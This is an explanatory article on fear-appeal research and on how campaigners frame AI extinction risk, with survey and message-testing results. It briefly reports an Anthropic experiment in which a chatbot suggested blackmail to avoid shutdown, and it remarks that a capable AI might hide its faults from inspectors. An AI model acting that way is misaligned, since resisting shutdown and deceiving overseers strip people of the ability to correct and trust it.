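A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behavior by describing a threat to the audience. In the early 1950s, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave Connecticut high school students more and less frightening lectures on dental hygiene, and the mildest one changed the students' habits most. Other researchers then found the opposite with other subjects. Stuteville (1970), in *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals*, suggested that fear works when people can remove the danger easily. After two women died from a spoiled can of tuna,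 Americans stopped buying tuna because they could eat something else, but smokers who heard about lung cancer would have had to give up smoking. He thought many smokers told themselves "I am the exception to the rule", though he admitted such defenses were hypothetical and nearly impossible to test.

The communication researcher Kim Witte combined these ideas in the extended parallel process model. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes what happens when someone hears a frightening message:

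1. The listener judges the threat, which means how bad it would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop there. American officials once urged some 80 million households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they did not think radon was a danger to them.
2. If the threat seems real, the listener judges efficacy. This has two parts: whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy), and whether they are able to take it (self-efficacy). If the message doesn't say, they rely on what they already believe.
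3. The listener compares the two. If efficacy outweighs the threat, they try to control the danger, for example by using sunscreen to prevent skin cancer. If the threat outweighs efficacy, they try to control their fear. They avoid the subject, deny the danger, or decide that the speaker is manipulating them.

The critical point is where the threat begins to outweigh efficacy. Suppose a listener rates a threat at 4 out of 10 and their ability to deal with it at 6. The model predicts that they will act. If a more frightening speaker raises the threat to 8 but says nothing new about the remedy, it predicts that the listener will give up. The numbers are only an illustration, and real studies have no natural way to put fear and confidence on the same scale. A critic can therefore always explain a failed message afterward by saying that it passed the critical point.

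The largest test of such claims is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pooled results from 248 samples with 27,372 people in all. In each sample, some people had received a frightening message, and others had received a milder message or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise support for a proposal from 50% to about 61%.

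Messages that assured people they could take the recommended action, or that it would work, had an average effect of 0.43. Messages without either assurance still had an effect of 0.21. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average, although some individual studies had negative results. In the few studies that compared moderate with strong fear appeals, the stronger ones did no better.

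They also tested predictions from terror management theory on the 89 samples whose message mentioned death, and found no support for them. Messages that mentioned death still worked on average. But when researchers measured the outcome on the same day, the average effect was 0.16 for messages that mentioned death and 0.34 for those that did not. When a message asked people to give up something that made them feel good about themselves, such as tanning, the figures were −0.11 and 0.48. Both differences are in the direction the theory predicts, which is some reason for caution about survival framing, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance.

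Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues reached a stricter conclusion in *Threatening communication* (2013). They found only six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behavior. In those six, threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high, by 0.31 standard deviations. An experiment by Wong and Cappella (2009), which Tannenbaum and colleagues include, shows a similar pattern for intentions to stop smoking. The more threatening message had no effect when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when efficacy was high (0.81).

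The two reviews can be reconciled, because people may already believe in a remedy that a message doesn't vouch for. For example, people who see a message about tooth decay may already believe that brushing works, even if the message never says so. Most of the studies in the larger review were about health, where people often already trust a remedy. Few people have any idea what they could do about superintelligence, so the average of 0.21 for messages that don't say a remedy works may be too high for AI.

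The audiences were unusual too. Their average age was about 23, and more than half of the samples were university students. In the 45 samples from the general population, the average effect was only 0.14, though the lower figure could be due to chance.

### Experiments on nuclear danger

Only 13 of the 248 samples concerned the environment or society. Some old experiments on nuclear weapons are closer to the case of AI, because they also dealt with a danger that most people could not escape on their own.

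*The Immediate and Delayed Effects of Fear Appeals on Attitudes* (Wahrman, 1963) describes a 1956 experiment in which Haefner used either a frightening message or a milder one to urge people to support a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, with international inspections. Immediately afterward, the milder message had changed more minds. Two weeks later, people who had heard the frightening message still differed clearly from a control group, while the effect of the milder one had faded to just short of statistical significance. The difference between the two was small, but it is a reason not to judge a frightening message only by people's immediate reactions.

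Wahrman played recordings about fallout shelters to 96 people. The frightening recordings did not disturb people more than the mild ones, so the main comparison failed. But people who did not change their minds tended to say that the message was not securely based on facts. That looks like the denial in Witte's third step, but a listener would also say that after hearing a weak argument.

It may matter who makes the claim. Murray Hewgill and Gerald Miller played an interview about fallout shelters to 90 members of a parent-teacher group in Flint, Michigan. Half of them heard a version with 13 added statements about injury or death to the listener's spouse and children. *The Use Of Fear Appeals*, a summary of the experiment, reports that the added statements made the interview more persuasive when the speaker was introduced as a professor of nuclear research, but made no difference when he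 was introduced as a high school student who had written a term paper.

People may also take in a threat to their loved ones when they would defensively dismiss a threat to themselves. Stuteville claims that "Watch out for that child!" works better on drivers than a warning that they themselves will be killed. He gives no data, but a 1965 experiment by Powell is consistent with his claim. Tannenbaum and colleagues calculated its effects as −0.52 for a threat to the listener, 0.84 for a threat to the listener's family, and 0.01 for a threat to the nation. Each figure comes from fewer than 30 people, all men, so the results justify little more than running a proper study.

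### "AI may kill you within ten years"

Witte's model makes fairly specific predictions about a sentence like this one.

Suppose a speaker says on television that AI could kill the viewers within ten years. Viewers will accept that the threat is severe, but many will doubt that it is likely, either because they do not believe AI could kill anyone or because ten years sounds far too soon. They will ignore the warning, as many people do with radon. Those who do believe it will wonder what they can do. The speaker has not told them, and they already know that they cannot switch off a data center and that the companies have never asked for their opinion. The model predicts that people who feel a serious threat and have no remedy will change the channel, make a joke about robots, or decide that the speaker is selling a book. Some may also lower their estimate of the danger, because that is the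 easiest way to feel better.

Now suppose the speaker adds, "Call your representative this week and ask them to support an international ban on superintelligence. Here is the number, and the call takes two minutes." Self-efficacy is now high, since nearly anyone can make a phone call. Concrete instructions do help. *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior* (Leventhal, Singer and Jones, 1965) reports that when people were urged to get tetanus shots, fear improved their attitudes and intentions, but those who received a specific plan were more likely to get the shot. The amount of fear did not affect how many people got it, although some fear was necessary.

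It is harder to convince people that the remedy works, which the model calls response efficacy. A tetanus shot protects the person who gets it, but one phone call will almost certainly not decide whether humanity survives. A thoughtful listener may conclude that the remedy is far too small for the threat, and in the model that leads back to denial. So the speaker also has to persuade people that many others will call and that governments have agreed to such limits before. Better evidence that a remedy works can make a big difference. *Fear Arousal, Efficacy, and Imminency* describes an experiment in which 1,204 schoolchildren heard talks about roundworms and could then ask for a drug. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' figures, the threat had an effect of 0.36 when the talk described a weak remedy and 1.71 when it described a strong one. Children who heard about a weak remedy also tended to play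 down the danger.

The model fits political action poorly, however. Witte's example of people controlling their fear includes neighbors of a nuclear reactor who hold angry protests. But for someone who wants to close a reactor or stop superintelligence, a protest is an attempt to control the danger. A researcher who used the model without adjusting it could count a successful campaign as a failure.

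### A nation watches its own destruction

In November 1983, ABC aired *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the area around Kansas City and the people who survive it for a while. According to Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers*, 100 million people watched it, and 62% of the televisions in use that night were tuned to it. The film closely resembles survival framing because it showed ordinary Americans what a danger to everyone would do to people like them. Overpeck (2012) describes how it produced weeks of news coverage and drew more of the public into the debate about nuclear weapons.

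Some researchers expected the film to fail for the reason Witte later set out in her model. Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, predicted that viewers would become less inclined to try to stop nuclear war, because the film frightened them without giving them a clear way to remove the threat. Steyaert and colleagues questioned 63 students before and after they watched it, along with 316 students who had not seen it. Viewers generally felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterward. Oddly, the students who had not watched became more favorable toward nuclear warfare. Most other studies of the film found nothing similar, and the two groups may have differed from the start because the students chose whether to watch.

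In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast of *The Day After* and again afterward, and found large changes in feelings and intentions. Early polls had suggested that the film changed little, but they had mostly asked about government policy. After the broadcast, people thought about nuclear war more, rated their chances of surviving one lower, and were less keen to survive it. They were also less confident that anything they did could help prevent it. Even so, they were more likely to say that they intended to take part in activities against nuclear war, and the increase was greatest among those who had watched.

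This result doesn't fit the model well, because the threat went up and efficacy went down, which should have led to avoidance. One possible explanation is that people did not have to invent a remedy. A large campaign to freeze the number of nuclear weapons was already under way in 1983, so anyone the film upset could find a petition or a meeting. Another is that people who have just been through a national argument about nuclear war may say they will do something and then not do it.

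Many of the changes also appeared in people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity and controversy around it, which reached nearly everyone. Without a group of Americans who had heard nothing about the film, they could not separate its effects from those of other events that month. The film also did not make war seem closer in the longer run. Another Powell notes in a master's thesis on the period that Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film came out.

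Trippenbach and colleagues consider the film a success and argue that it could succeed because people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Nobody has seen a city destroyed by a superintelligence. The argument is plausible, but the studies of the film did not test it or compare viewers who remembered the war with younger ones who had only read about it.

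## How do communicators make AI danger personal?

AI has caused no disaster comparable to Hiroshima, so speakers who want to make its danger personal start from something familiar to their audience, such as a child or a flight. Many of the best-known examples date from 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4.

### Your children

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign it, because he thought it asked for far too little. In an essay that TIME published on March 29, he wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions "is that literally everyone on Earth will die".

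Later in the essay, Yudkowsky quoted an email from his partner, who had been overwhelmed to see how well GPT-4 did on standardized tests on the same day that a girl called Nina lost a tooth. He wrote that when people in the field grieve as a daughter loses her first tooth, because they think she won't grow up, it is too late to haggle over a six-month pause.

Readers can follow this by imagining that a child they know will never grow up, without having to estimate a probability. The email also makes Yudkowsky's sincerity hard to doubt, although sincere people can be wrong.

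Children are part of his political argument too. He wants an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, and wants governments to be willing to bomb a data center that breaks it. He argues that politicians will agree to something so drastic only if they realize that otherwise "their own kids are going to die too".

John Sherman, a former television journalist, launched the podcast *For Humanity* later that year. Brockel Press (2023) repeats Yudkowsky's phrase about everyone on Earth in the headline of its post about the launch. The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity* page says the show is "for regular people" and solely about human extinction, which it says could come in as little as 2 to 10 years. Sherman speaks more bluntly than Yudkowsky about other people's families, describing extinction in Center for AI Safety's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* as "quite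 literally your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered". The announcement also mentions plans for new shows that appeal to humor and parental instinct, and says the podcast had more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers after 18 months.

People can sympathize with Yudkowsky's partner without accepting the argument. Sherman's sentence is a claim about the listener's own family, so the listener has to accept it, reject it or change the subject. In Powell's small 1965 experiment, a threat to the family persuaded men more than a threat to themselves, which is a slight reason to expect Sherman's approach to work. But according to The AI Risk Network's notes, an episode of *For Humanity* with the journalist Jacob Ward covered the view that focusing only on extinction alienates the public.

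### Saying "die"

Specialists usually talk about "AI safety" or about "alignment", which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Neither term refers to death, and both have meant different things to different people. *Alignment and safety part one* jokes about future historians trying to follow the arguments.

Someone who hears "existential risk" has to translate it into "people die" and then into "I die". Some people in the field started to call alignment "notkilleveryoneism", a joking name that saves listeners the first translation. A technical post on MIRI's blog (2023) refers to an "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)" problem, with the proper term in brackets.

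The word is too odd for most audiences, but ordinary English works as well. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the AI research nonprofit Palisade Research, describes his own approach in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Strangers did not understand the field's jargon, so in bars and Ubers he now tells them, "I think we might all die." They usually want to hear more. (People in bars are a friendly audience, and wanting to hear more is not the same as being convinced.)

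The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, is a prediction without a "might". When Yascha Mounk asked Soares what the title meant, he explained that "it" is artificial superintelligence. "Anyone" contradicts the race framing, in which the outcome depends on who builds it first. "Everyone" includes the reader, so the title implies that the reader would die too.

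The book's title gives no date, but Soares' interviews supply a timeframe. The introduction to Bateman and Soares (2025), *Will AI Kill Us All?*, says his argument is about human extinction "in our lifetimes". The book became a *New York Times* bestseller and was endorsed by the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Mark Ruffalo, though 80,000 Hours notes that it also received many negative reviews.

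Communicators can honestly say that AI will kill everyone only if they expect it to. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment improves. If that happens, he wrote, "then most people could die", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Someone with this terrifying forecast still cannot honestly say that everyone will die.

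### Borrowing the experts' credibility

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI that hundreds of experts signed in 2023. The signatories agreed that reducing this risk should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and ...". The statement includes no probability, date, explanation or remedy, so people who disagreed about these could sign it. The signatories included the three most-cited AI researchers (Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever) and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

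ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, bases its public appeal on this statement. Its headline is that top experts say AI "poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". That goes further than the statement, which compares how much priority the dangers deserve, not how likely they are. The page also shows the company heads' names above a call to prohibit superintelligence, although the statement they signed doesn't mention a ban and their companies are trying to build the technology.

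A listener who defers to experts judges whether they deserve trust, which is easier than judging whether their argument is right. Patients do the same with doctors. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI, encourages this deference. Its *Communication Strategy* advises speakers to show people expert surveys, because the warning is so extreme that their gut reaction is to dismiss it as crazy talk. The experiment in Flint, where adding warnings of danger to the family worked only when a professor gave them, supports this advice.

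Deferring to experts works less well when they disagree. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, so someone who trusts credentials can find credentialed experts on either side. Some of the experts whom campaigners quote also have little faith in their own numbers. Asked in 2011 how likely extinction was within about a year of human-level AI, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders* quotes this answer, as does *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* on the book's website, which also includes his comment that he doesn't think anybody has a good estimate.

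PauseAI also tells its speakers to use simple language, show their worry and anger, and emphasize uncertainty. It says they should not declare that AI will take over, because nobody can predict the future. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is hard to reconcile with that rule. A speaker who is certain of disaster also can't follow both that rule and another of PauseAI's, which forbids speakers to play down their worry for tactical reasons.

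### Would you get on the plane?

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit best known for criticizing social media. In their talk *The AI Dilemma* on March 9, 2023, they said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. Harris then asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half of the engineers who built it said there was a 10% chance that everybody on board would go down.

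The talk has had 3.6 million views, according to Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma*. *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences* records that when Raskin repeated the comparison on NBC, the anchor, Lester Holt, replied, "Leave me at the gate!" The talk was mostly about other things, though. Raskin called runaway superintelligence a real concern but told the audience it was not their subject that day.

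The survey behind the comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* traces the figure to a 2022 survey that went to 4,271 people. Of those invited, 738 replied and 162, or about 4%, answered the question about control. The 4% may understate the response rate, because long surveys often show each question to only some participants. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored an invitation to a later survey of AI researchers, suspects such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard.

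As in the 2023 survey, the question also covered disempowerment, which Harris left out. In the plane analogy, some of the engineers might have meant that the passengers would land alive but never be allowed off. The other half gave lower figures, which the audience never heard. If that half all said 0% and the worried half all said exactly 10%, the average estimate would be 5%, and few people would board at that risk either.

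The comparison between AI and a plane is accurate in some important ways. The passengers would die together, and they depend on others to inspect the engines because they can't do it themselves. Airlines also have to show that a plane is safe before they sell tickets, and nobody expects passengers to prove that it will crash. Someone who wants proof that superintelligence would be fatal before agreeing to any limits is applying a standard they would reject for air travel.

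But Holt could stay off the plane, whereas nobody can opt out while the rest of humanity builds superintelligence. The analogy therefore suggests an easy remedy that doesn't exist for AI. In Witte's terms, it gives listeners a feeling of efficacy that disappears as soon as they ask what refusing to board would mean in the case of AI.

Aircraft engineers also differ from AI researchers. They have records of millions of flights and can test each part, so their 10% would be close to a measurement. AI researchers have never observed a superintelligence, so their 10% is based on less evidence. This doesn't make the real situation safer, since a capable AI system, unlike a plane, might conceal its faults from inspectors.

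The plane comparison also makes it seem that refusing means giving up little. A passenger who refuses to board misses a trip, but a world that stops short of superintelligence would lose or delay any benefits it could bring, perhaps including new medicines. Someone fleeing a wildfire might sensibly board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. People who describe AI development as a race see the situation somewhat like this, because they think stopping is dangerous too.

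In Axios's more careful version, Boeing's head of safety tells passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This version separates present chatbots from future superintelligence and leaves open the option of flying today's planes. It is also less frightening to someone already on board.

Soares has a plane analogy of his own. Aric Floyd, who presents videos for 80,000 Hours, uses it at the end of one of them and writes that he can't get the analogy out of his head.

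Communicators also compare AI development to games of chance, as in the title of *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice*. Russian roulette is a harsher comparison. One bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives a 17% chance of death, which is within Hinton's range of 10% to 20%. But a Russian roulette player chooses to play and gains nothing by surviving, while AI companies expect large benefits and expose everyone else to the risk.

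### AI and the road

A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is hard to feel, so a speaker can turn it into a yearly risk and compare it with a familiar one, such as the risk of dying in traffic. Some insiders would accept the 10% figure, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance higher.

Suppose the risk is the same every year and call it r. A person survives all ten years with probability (1 − r)^10, which has to equal 0.9. So

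r = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

or about 1.05% a year. (It is slightly more than 1% because ten years at exactly 1% add up to only 9.6%.)

*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the federal traffic safety agency NHTSA, estimates that 36,640 people died in US traffic crashes in 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026) puts the population at 341.8 million, so the average American's risk of dying in a crash that year was about 0.0107%, or 1 in 9,300. If the 10% figure is right, AI is as dangerous to the average American in one year as traffic is in 98 years.

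The answer depends almost entirely on the first number:

| Chance of dying from AI within ten years | Chance per year | Compared with the road |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.7% | 625 times as high |
| 10% | 1.05% | 98 times as high |
| 1% | 0.10% | 9 times as high |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | slightly lower |

The 10% risk from AI is a judgment, while the traffic risk is a measured frequency. NHTSA's figure for 2025 is an early estimate, which the agency will correct as it gathers police reports. Its later *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts deaths in the first quarter of 2026 at 7,770, down 4.3% from a year earlier. Nobody can check the 10% this way, because if humanity is still alive in ten years, a person who said 10% and a person who said 0% can both claim to have been right.

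Spreading the risk evenly is also artificial. According to MIRI, the danger of extinction is small until somebody builds a superintelligence, and large after that. A yearly risk of 1.05% would mean about 3.6 million American deaths a year on average, but no actual year would have that toll, because extinction kills either nobody or everybody. Road deaths occur at a steady rate, but the risk varies from person to person. The death rate per mile in New Mexico is more than three times Rhode Island's, and drivers can lower their own risk by staying sober and wearing a seat belt.

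The comparison is still useful. AI and traffic pose equal risks if the ten-year chance of dying from AI is about 1 in 930. Anyone who believes the chance is higher should regard AI as the greater threat to their life, even if they think 10% is wildly exaggerated.

### A story on video

A story is easier to take in than a probability, because viewers only have to follow what happens next. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in 2025, describes how AI might transform the world within a few years and how people might lose control of it. 80,000 Hours made it the subject of the first video on its YouTube channel, AI in Context. *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), as the video is titled, presents the scenario and suggests what viewers can do.

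The team expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*, gives the actual figures, along with those for a second video about the day Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler":

| | *AI 2027* video | "MechaHitler" video |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
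| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Approximate cost, including staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |

Messinger and Floyd (2026) report in *New Video* that by March 2026 the first video had passed 10 million views and the second 3 million. These are very large audiences for the subject, and an hour of viewing time for the first video cost about 11 cents. But one person can account for several views, and the average view of the first video lasted less than ten minutes, so many viewers probably missed the ending. Messinger credits the topic, story, cinematic look and presenter, and thinks constant testing of titles and thumbnails was crucial. The team has no good data on who watches or whether the videos change what anyone does.

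Some viewers complained of alarmism or speculation. One critic, Matt Reardon, objected that the first video didn't make an argument. Stories in general have this weakness. Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as told, because two things can't be more likely together than either is alone. But the same details can make the story feel more likely to an audience.

The third video, released in March 2026, retells the fictional scenario from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and tries to set out the argument as well. One commenter praised it but thought it might be too technical for a general audience.

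### Paying creators to spread the warning

Few campaign groups can attract millions of viewers on their own. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel together received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, while one video it paid another creator to collaborate on received 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of the popular science show *SciShow* that drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, has funded 30 projects to make videos and other content, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of what they made in that time was about AI's effects on society.

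Creators bring audiences who already trust them and might never search for a video about extinction. Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow, mostly talks about AI and work, and about 70% of her TikTok audience are women.

Creators don't always share their sponsors' beliefs. Hank Green, who presents *SciShow*, says he takes the warnings seriously but leans toward thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us". His doubts may make him more credible to skeptical viewers, but viewers who learn about the payment may trust him less.

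Creators also have to compete for clicks. Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Hardly anyone watched until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then got 10 million views. He drew more viewers by choosing the most frightening word the paper could support, and a less scrupulous creator could exaggerate to do the same.

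### What the audience can do

Yudkowsky's essay gives ordinary readers almost nothing to do. It asks governments for a worldwide ban, and he added a note two days later saying he didn't expect them to agree. The *AI 2027* video ended with some suggestions, but one viewer commented on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, the post that announced the video, that it left a feeling of "oh gosh, there's nothing I can do". Messinger admits that the team wants viewers to act but isn't sure how. The web page for the third video is for people who want to learn more, gain skills or find work in the field, and a commenter asked for options for everyone else, such as donating or meeting others.

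ControlAI makes the much simpler request that people message their lawmakers. One video it helped make is called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The title fits Witte's model because it combines a personal threat with an action anyone can take, although it also reads like a clickbait advertisement.

ControlAI says more than 100 British lawmakers support its campaign partly because the public has sent them thousands of messages. But it has also briefed more than 300 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024, and those briefings may explain much of the support. Signing on to a campaign also falls far short of passing a law, and even further short of agreeing to a treaty that binds China and the United States.

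PauseAI asks its followers to give more of their time by coming to events and joining local groups. It tells speakers to make individuals feel responsible, since "there are no adults in the room right now". That could motivate people or overwhelm them. PauseAI's guide warns that dread stops people from acting, so speakers should also give reasons for hope, such as the international bans on blinding laser weapons and on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. These examples show that countries can agree to give up a technology. But neither technology offered its owners anything like the wealth and power that AI companies expect from superintelligence.

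## Which messages do people say would make them act?

PauseAI and ControlAI hope that people who hear AI may kill them will go to a meeting or write to a lawmaker. Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that many will, because of the three psychological barriers discussed earlier, and think campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. In October 2025 they asked Americans which messages would make them most likely to act on AI, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst.

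### Eighteen messages on six themes

The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes, kept them similar in length, and surveyed 1,063 people online on October 20 and 21.

When people rate messages one at a time, many of them give nearly everything a high mark. The researchers therefore used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, which forces people to choose:

1. Each person sees a random four of the 18 messages and chooses the most compelling and the least compelling.
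2. They do this 15 times, with a new set of four each time.
3. The researchers work out from all the choices how strongly people prefer each message to the others.

The simplest way to score a message is

net score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

With 1,063 people, 15 questions and four messages per question, each message appears about 3,540 times. If people choose a message as the most compelling 1,200 times and as the least compelling 600 times, its net score is (1,200 − 600) / 3,540, or about 0.17. Scores can range from −1, for a message chosen as the least compelling every time it appears, to 1, for a message always chosen as the most compelling.

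The six themes did very differently:

| Theme | Result | Groups that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | Strongest among people aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, with the least variation between messages | Strong among people aged 65 and over and among women; second choice of people without children |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Strongest among Trump voters and the oldest people |
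| Inequality | Tended to be least compelling | Strongest among people aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Tended to be least compelling | Strongest among people aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average | Fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24 |

In the paper's detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most groups and fourth among the youngest adults. That is slightly better than the abstract's summary, which says it did worst "across all demographics".

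For jobs and children, messages that stated a risk directly did better than those that told a story or said that many people agreed. One story did especially badly: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It pulled down the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have scored about zero.

### What the ranking leaves out

MaxDiff compares messages only with each other. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some messages must end up with negative scores even if people like all of them. A country where any of the 18 messages would get everybody to sign a petition could produce exactly the same ranking as a country where none of them would get anybody to sign. The test can therefore show that people find extinction messages less compelling than the other messages on the list, but not that extinction messages fail to move people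 to act.

An average can also hide a small group of enthusiasts. Suppose a tenth of people chose a message as the most compelling every time they saw it, while everyone else never did and chose it as the least compelling a quarter of the time. Its net score would be

0.10 − 0.90 × 0.25 = −0.125

A campaign that needs a few thousand committed volunteers might want that message more than one that everybody mildly prefers, even though it looks like a failure.

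Each theme was represented by only three messages, so one clumsy sentence could weaken a theme's result. If a sentence about a therapist can do this to mental health, a sentence about extinction could do it to existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues think the theme matters more than the wording, but acknowledge that they tested only a tiny part of what a campaigner could say. Each message was also a single sentence, which is enough to convey a threat to listeners' jobs but too short for the several steps of the argument that superintelligence would kill everyone.

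The test also didn't require anyone to do anything, and people are often poor judges of what would make them act. The researchers' own focus groups raise doubts about the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. People who find a message about jobs compelling may therefore respond by retraining rather than by taking political action.

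Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to get the public involved in AI. The other two work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All three organizations have a professional interest in the question, and the researchers argue for their conclusion at length before describing the test. But they take the risk of extinction seriously and want governments to reduce it, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to lose.

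They also cite evidence of what people do outside surveys. Google searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when the one-sentence statement came out in May 2023 and hardly moved during the British government's AI safety summit that November. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they surged as the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. This fits the advice to talk about children. But one surge mainly reflects heavy coverage of a terrible story, and many of the people searching may have wanted to know what the law said rather than to change it.

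### What people already worry about

The advice to talk about jobs and children came partly from an earlier survey, Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). In June 2025 it polled more than 10,000 people, about 2,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked low among the problems they considered important, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When asked about AI itself, 60% were concerned that it would disrupt relationships and 57% that it would affect jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI.

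Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one more thing that makes life less secure, along with rising prices and powerful companies they don't trust, rather than as a separate problem. Women and people with lower incomes worried more than average. In focus groups, people talked about respect and being replaceable as much as about pay. If the conclusion is right, campaigners can reach people through worries they already have, without making AI their top concern.

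AI may have moved up the list since then. In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, just over a third put AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). That poll asked about the future and included countries such as India, Brazil and Nigeria, so the difference from 2025 does not reliably measure change.

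Seismic also used its survey to look for the people who would be easiest to mobilize. Participants said where they stood between the two statements in each of 15 opposing pairs. The researchers condensed the answers into fewer dimensions and used a computer to sort people with similar answers into 20 groups. They picked out five groups that were more likely than average to take civic action and that either worried about AI or felt their jobs were exposed to it.

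Seismic recommends two of its five audience groups in particular. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" mostly have mid-level office jobs, often technical ones, and are twice as likely as the average person to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians", estimated by Seismic at 31.2 million people, are older, richer and more progressive, and they vote and sign petitions. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs but worry about the world their children will inherit, and 57% are concerned about AI making decisions in war. This makes them a promising audience for warnings about catastrophe as well as warnings about children.

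Groups like these are useful for deciding where to advertise. But the researchers chose them because they were concerned and active, so those traits aren't findings. The researchers also didn't ask anyone in the June survey to compare the 18 messages, so the results can't show which of them would work on a World Guardian.

### A petition people could actually sign

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, ran an experiment that came closer to measuring real behavior. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" in which polls find majorities worried about AI, but few of those people join anything. The lab planned to have people read about different harms, then measure both what they intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

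*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur who is new to AI safety, reports the results for 3,467 British adults. On an index of willingness to act, the scores were:

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The scores are not percentages, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is impressive evidence that people will sign a petition, but the essay doesn't break the figure down by harm, so we can't tell which text persuaded them.

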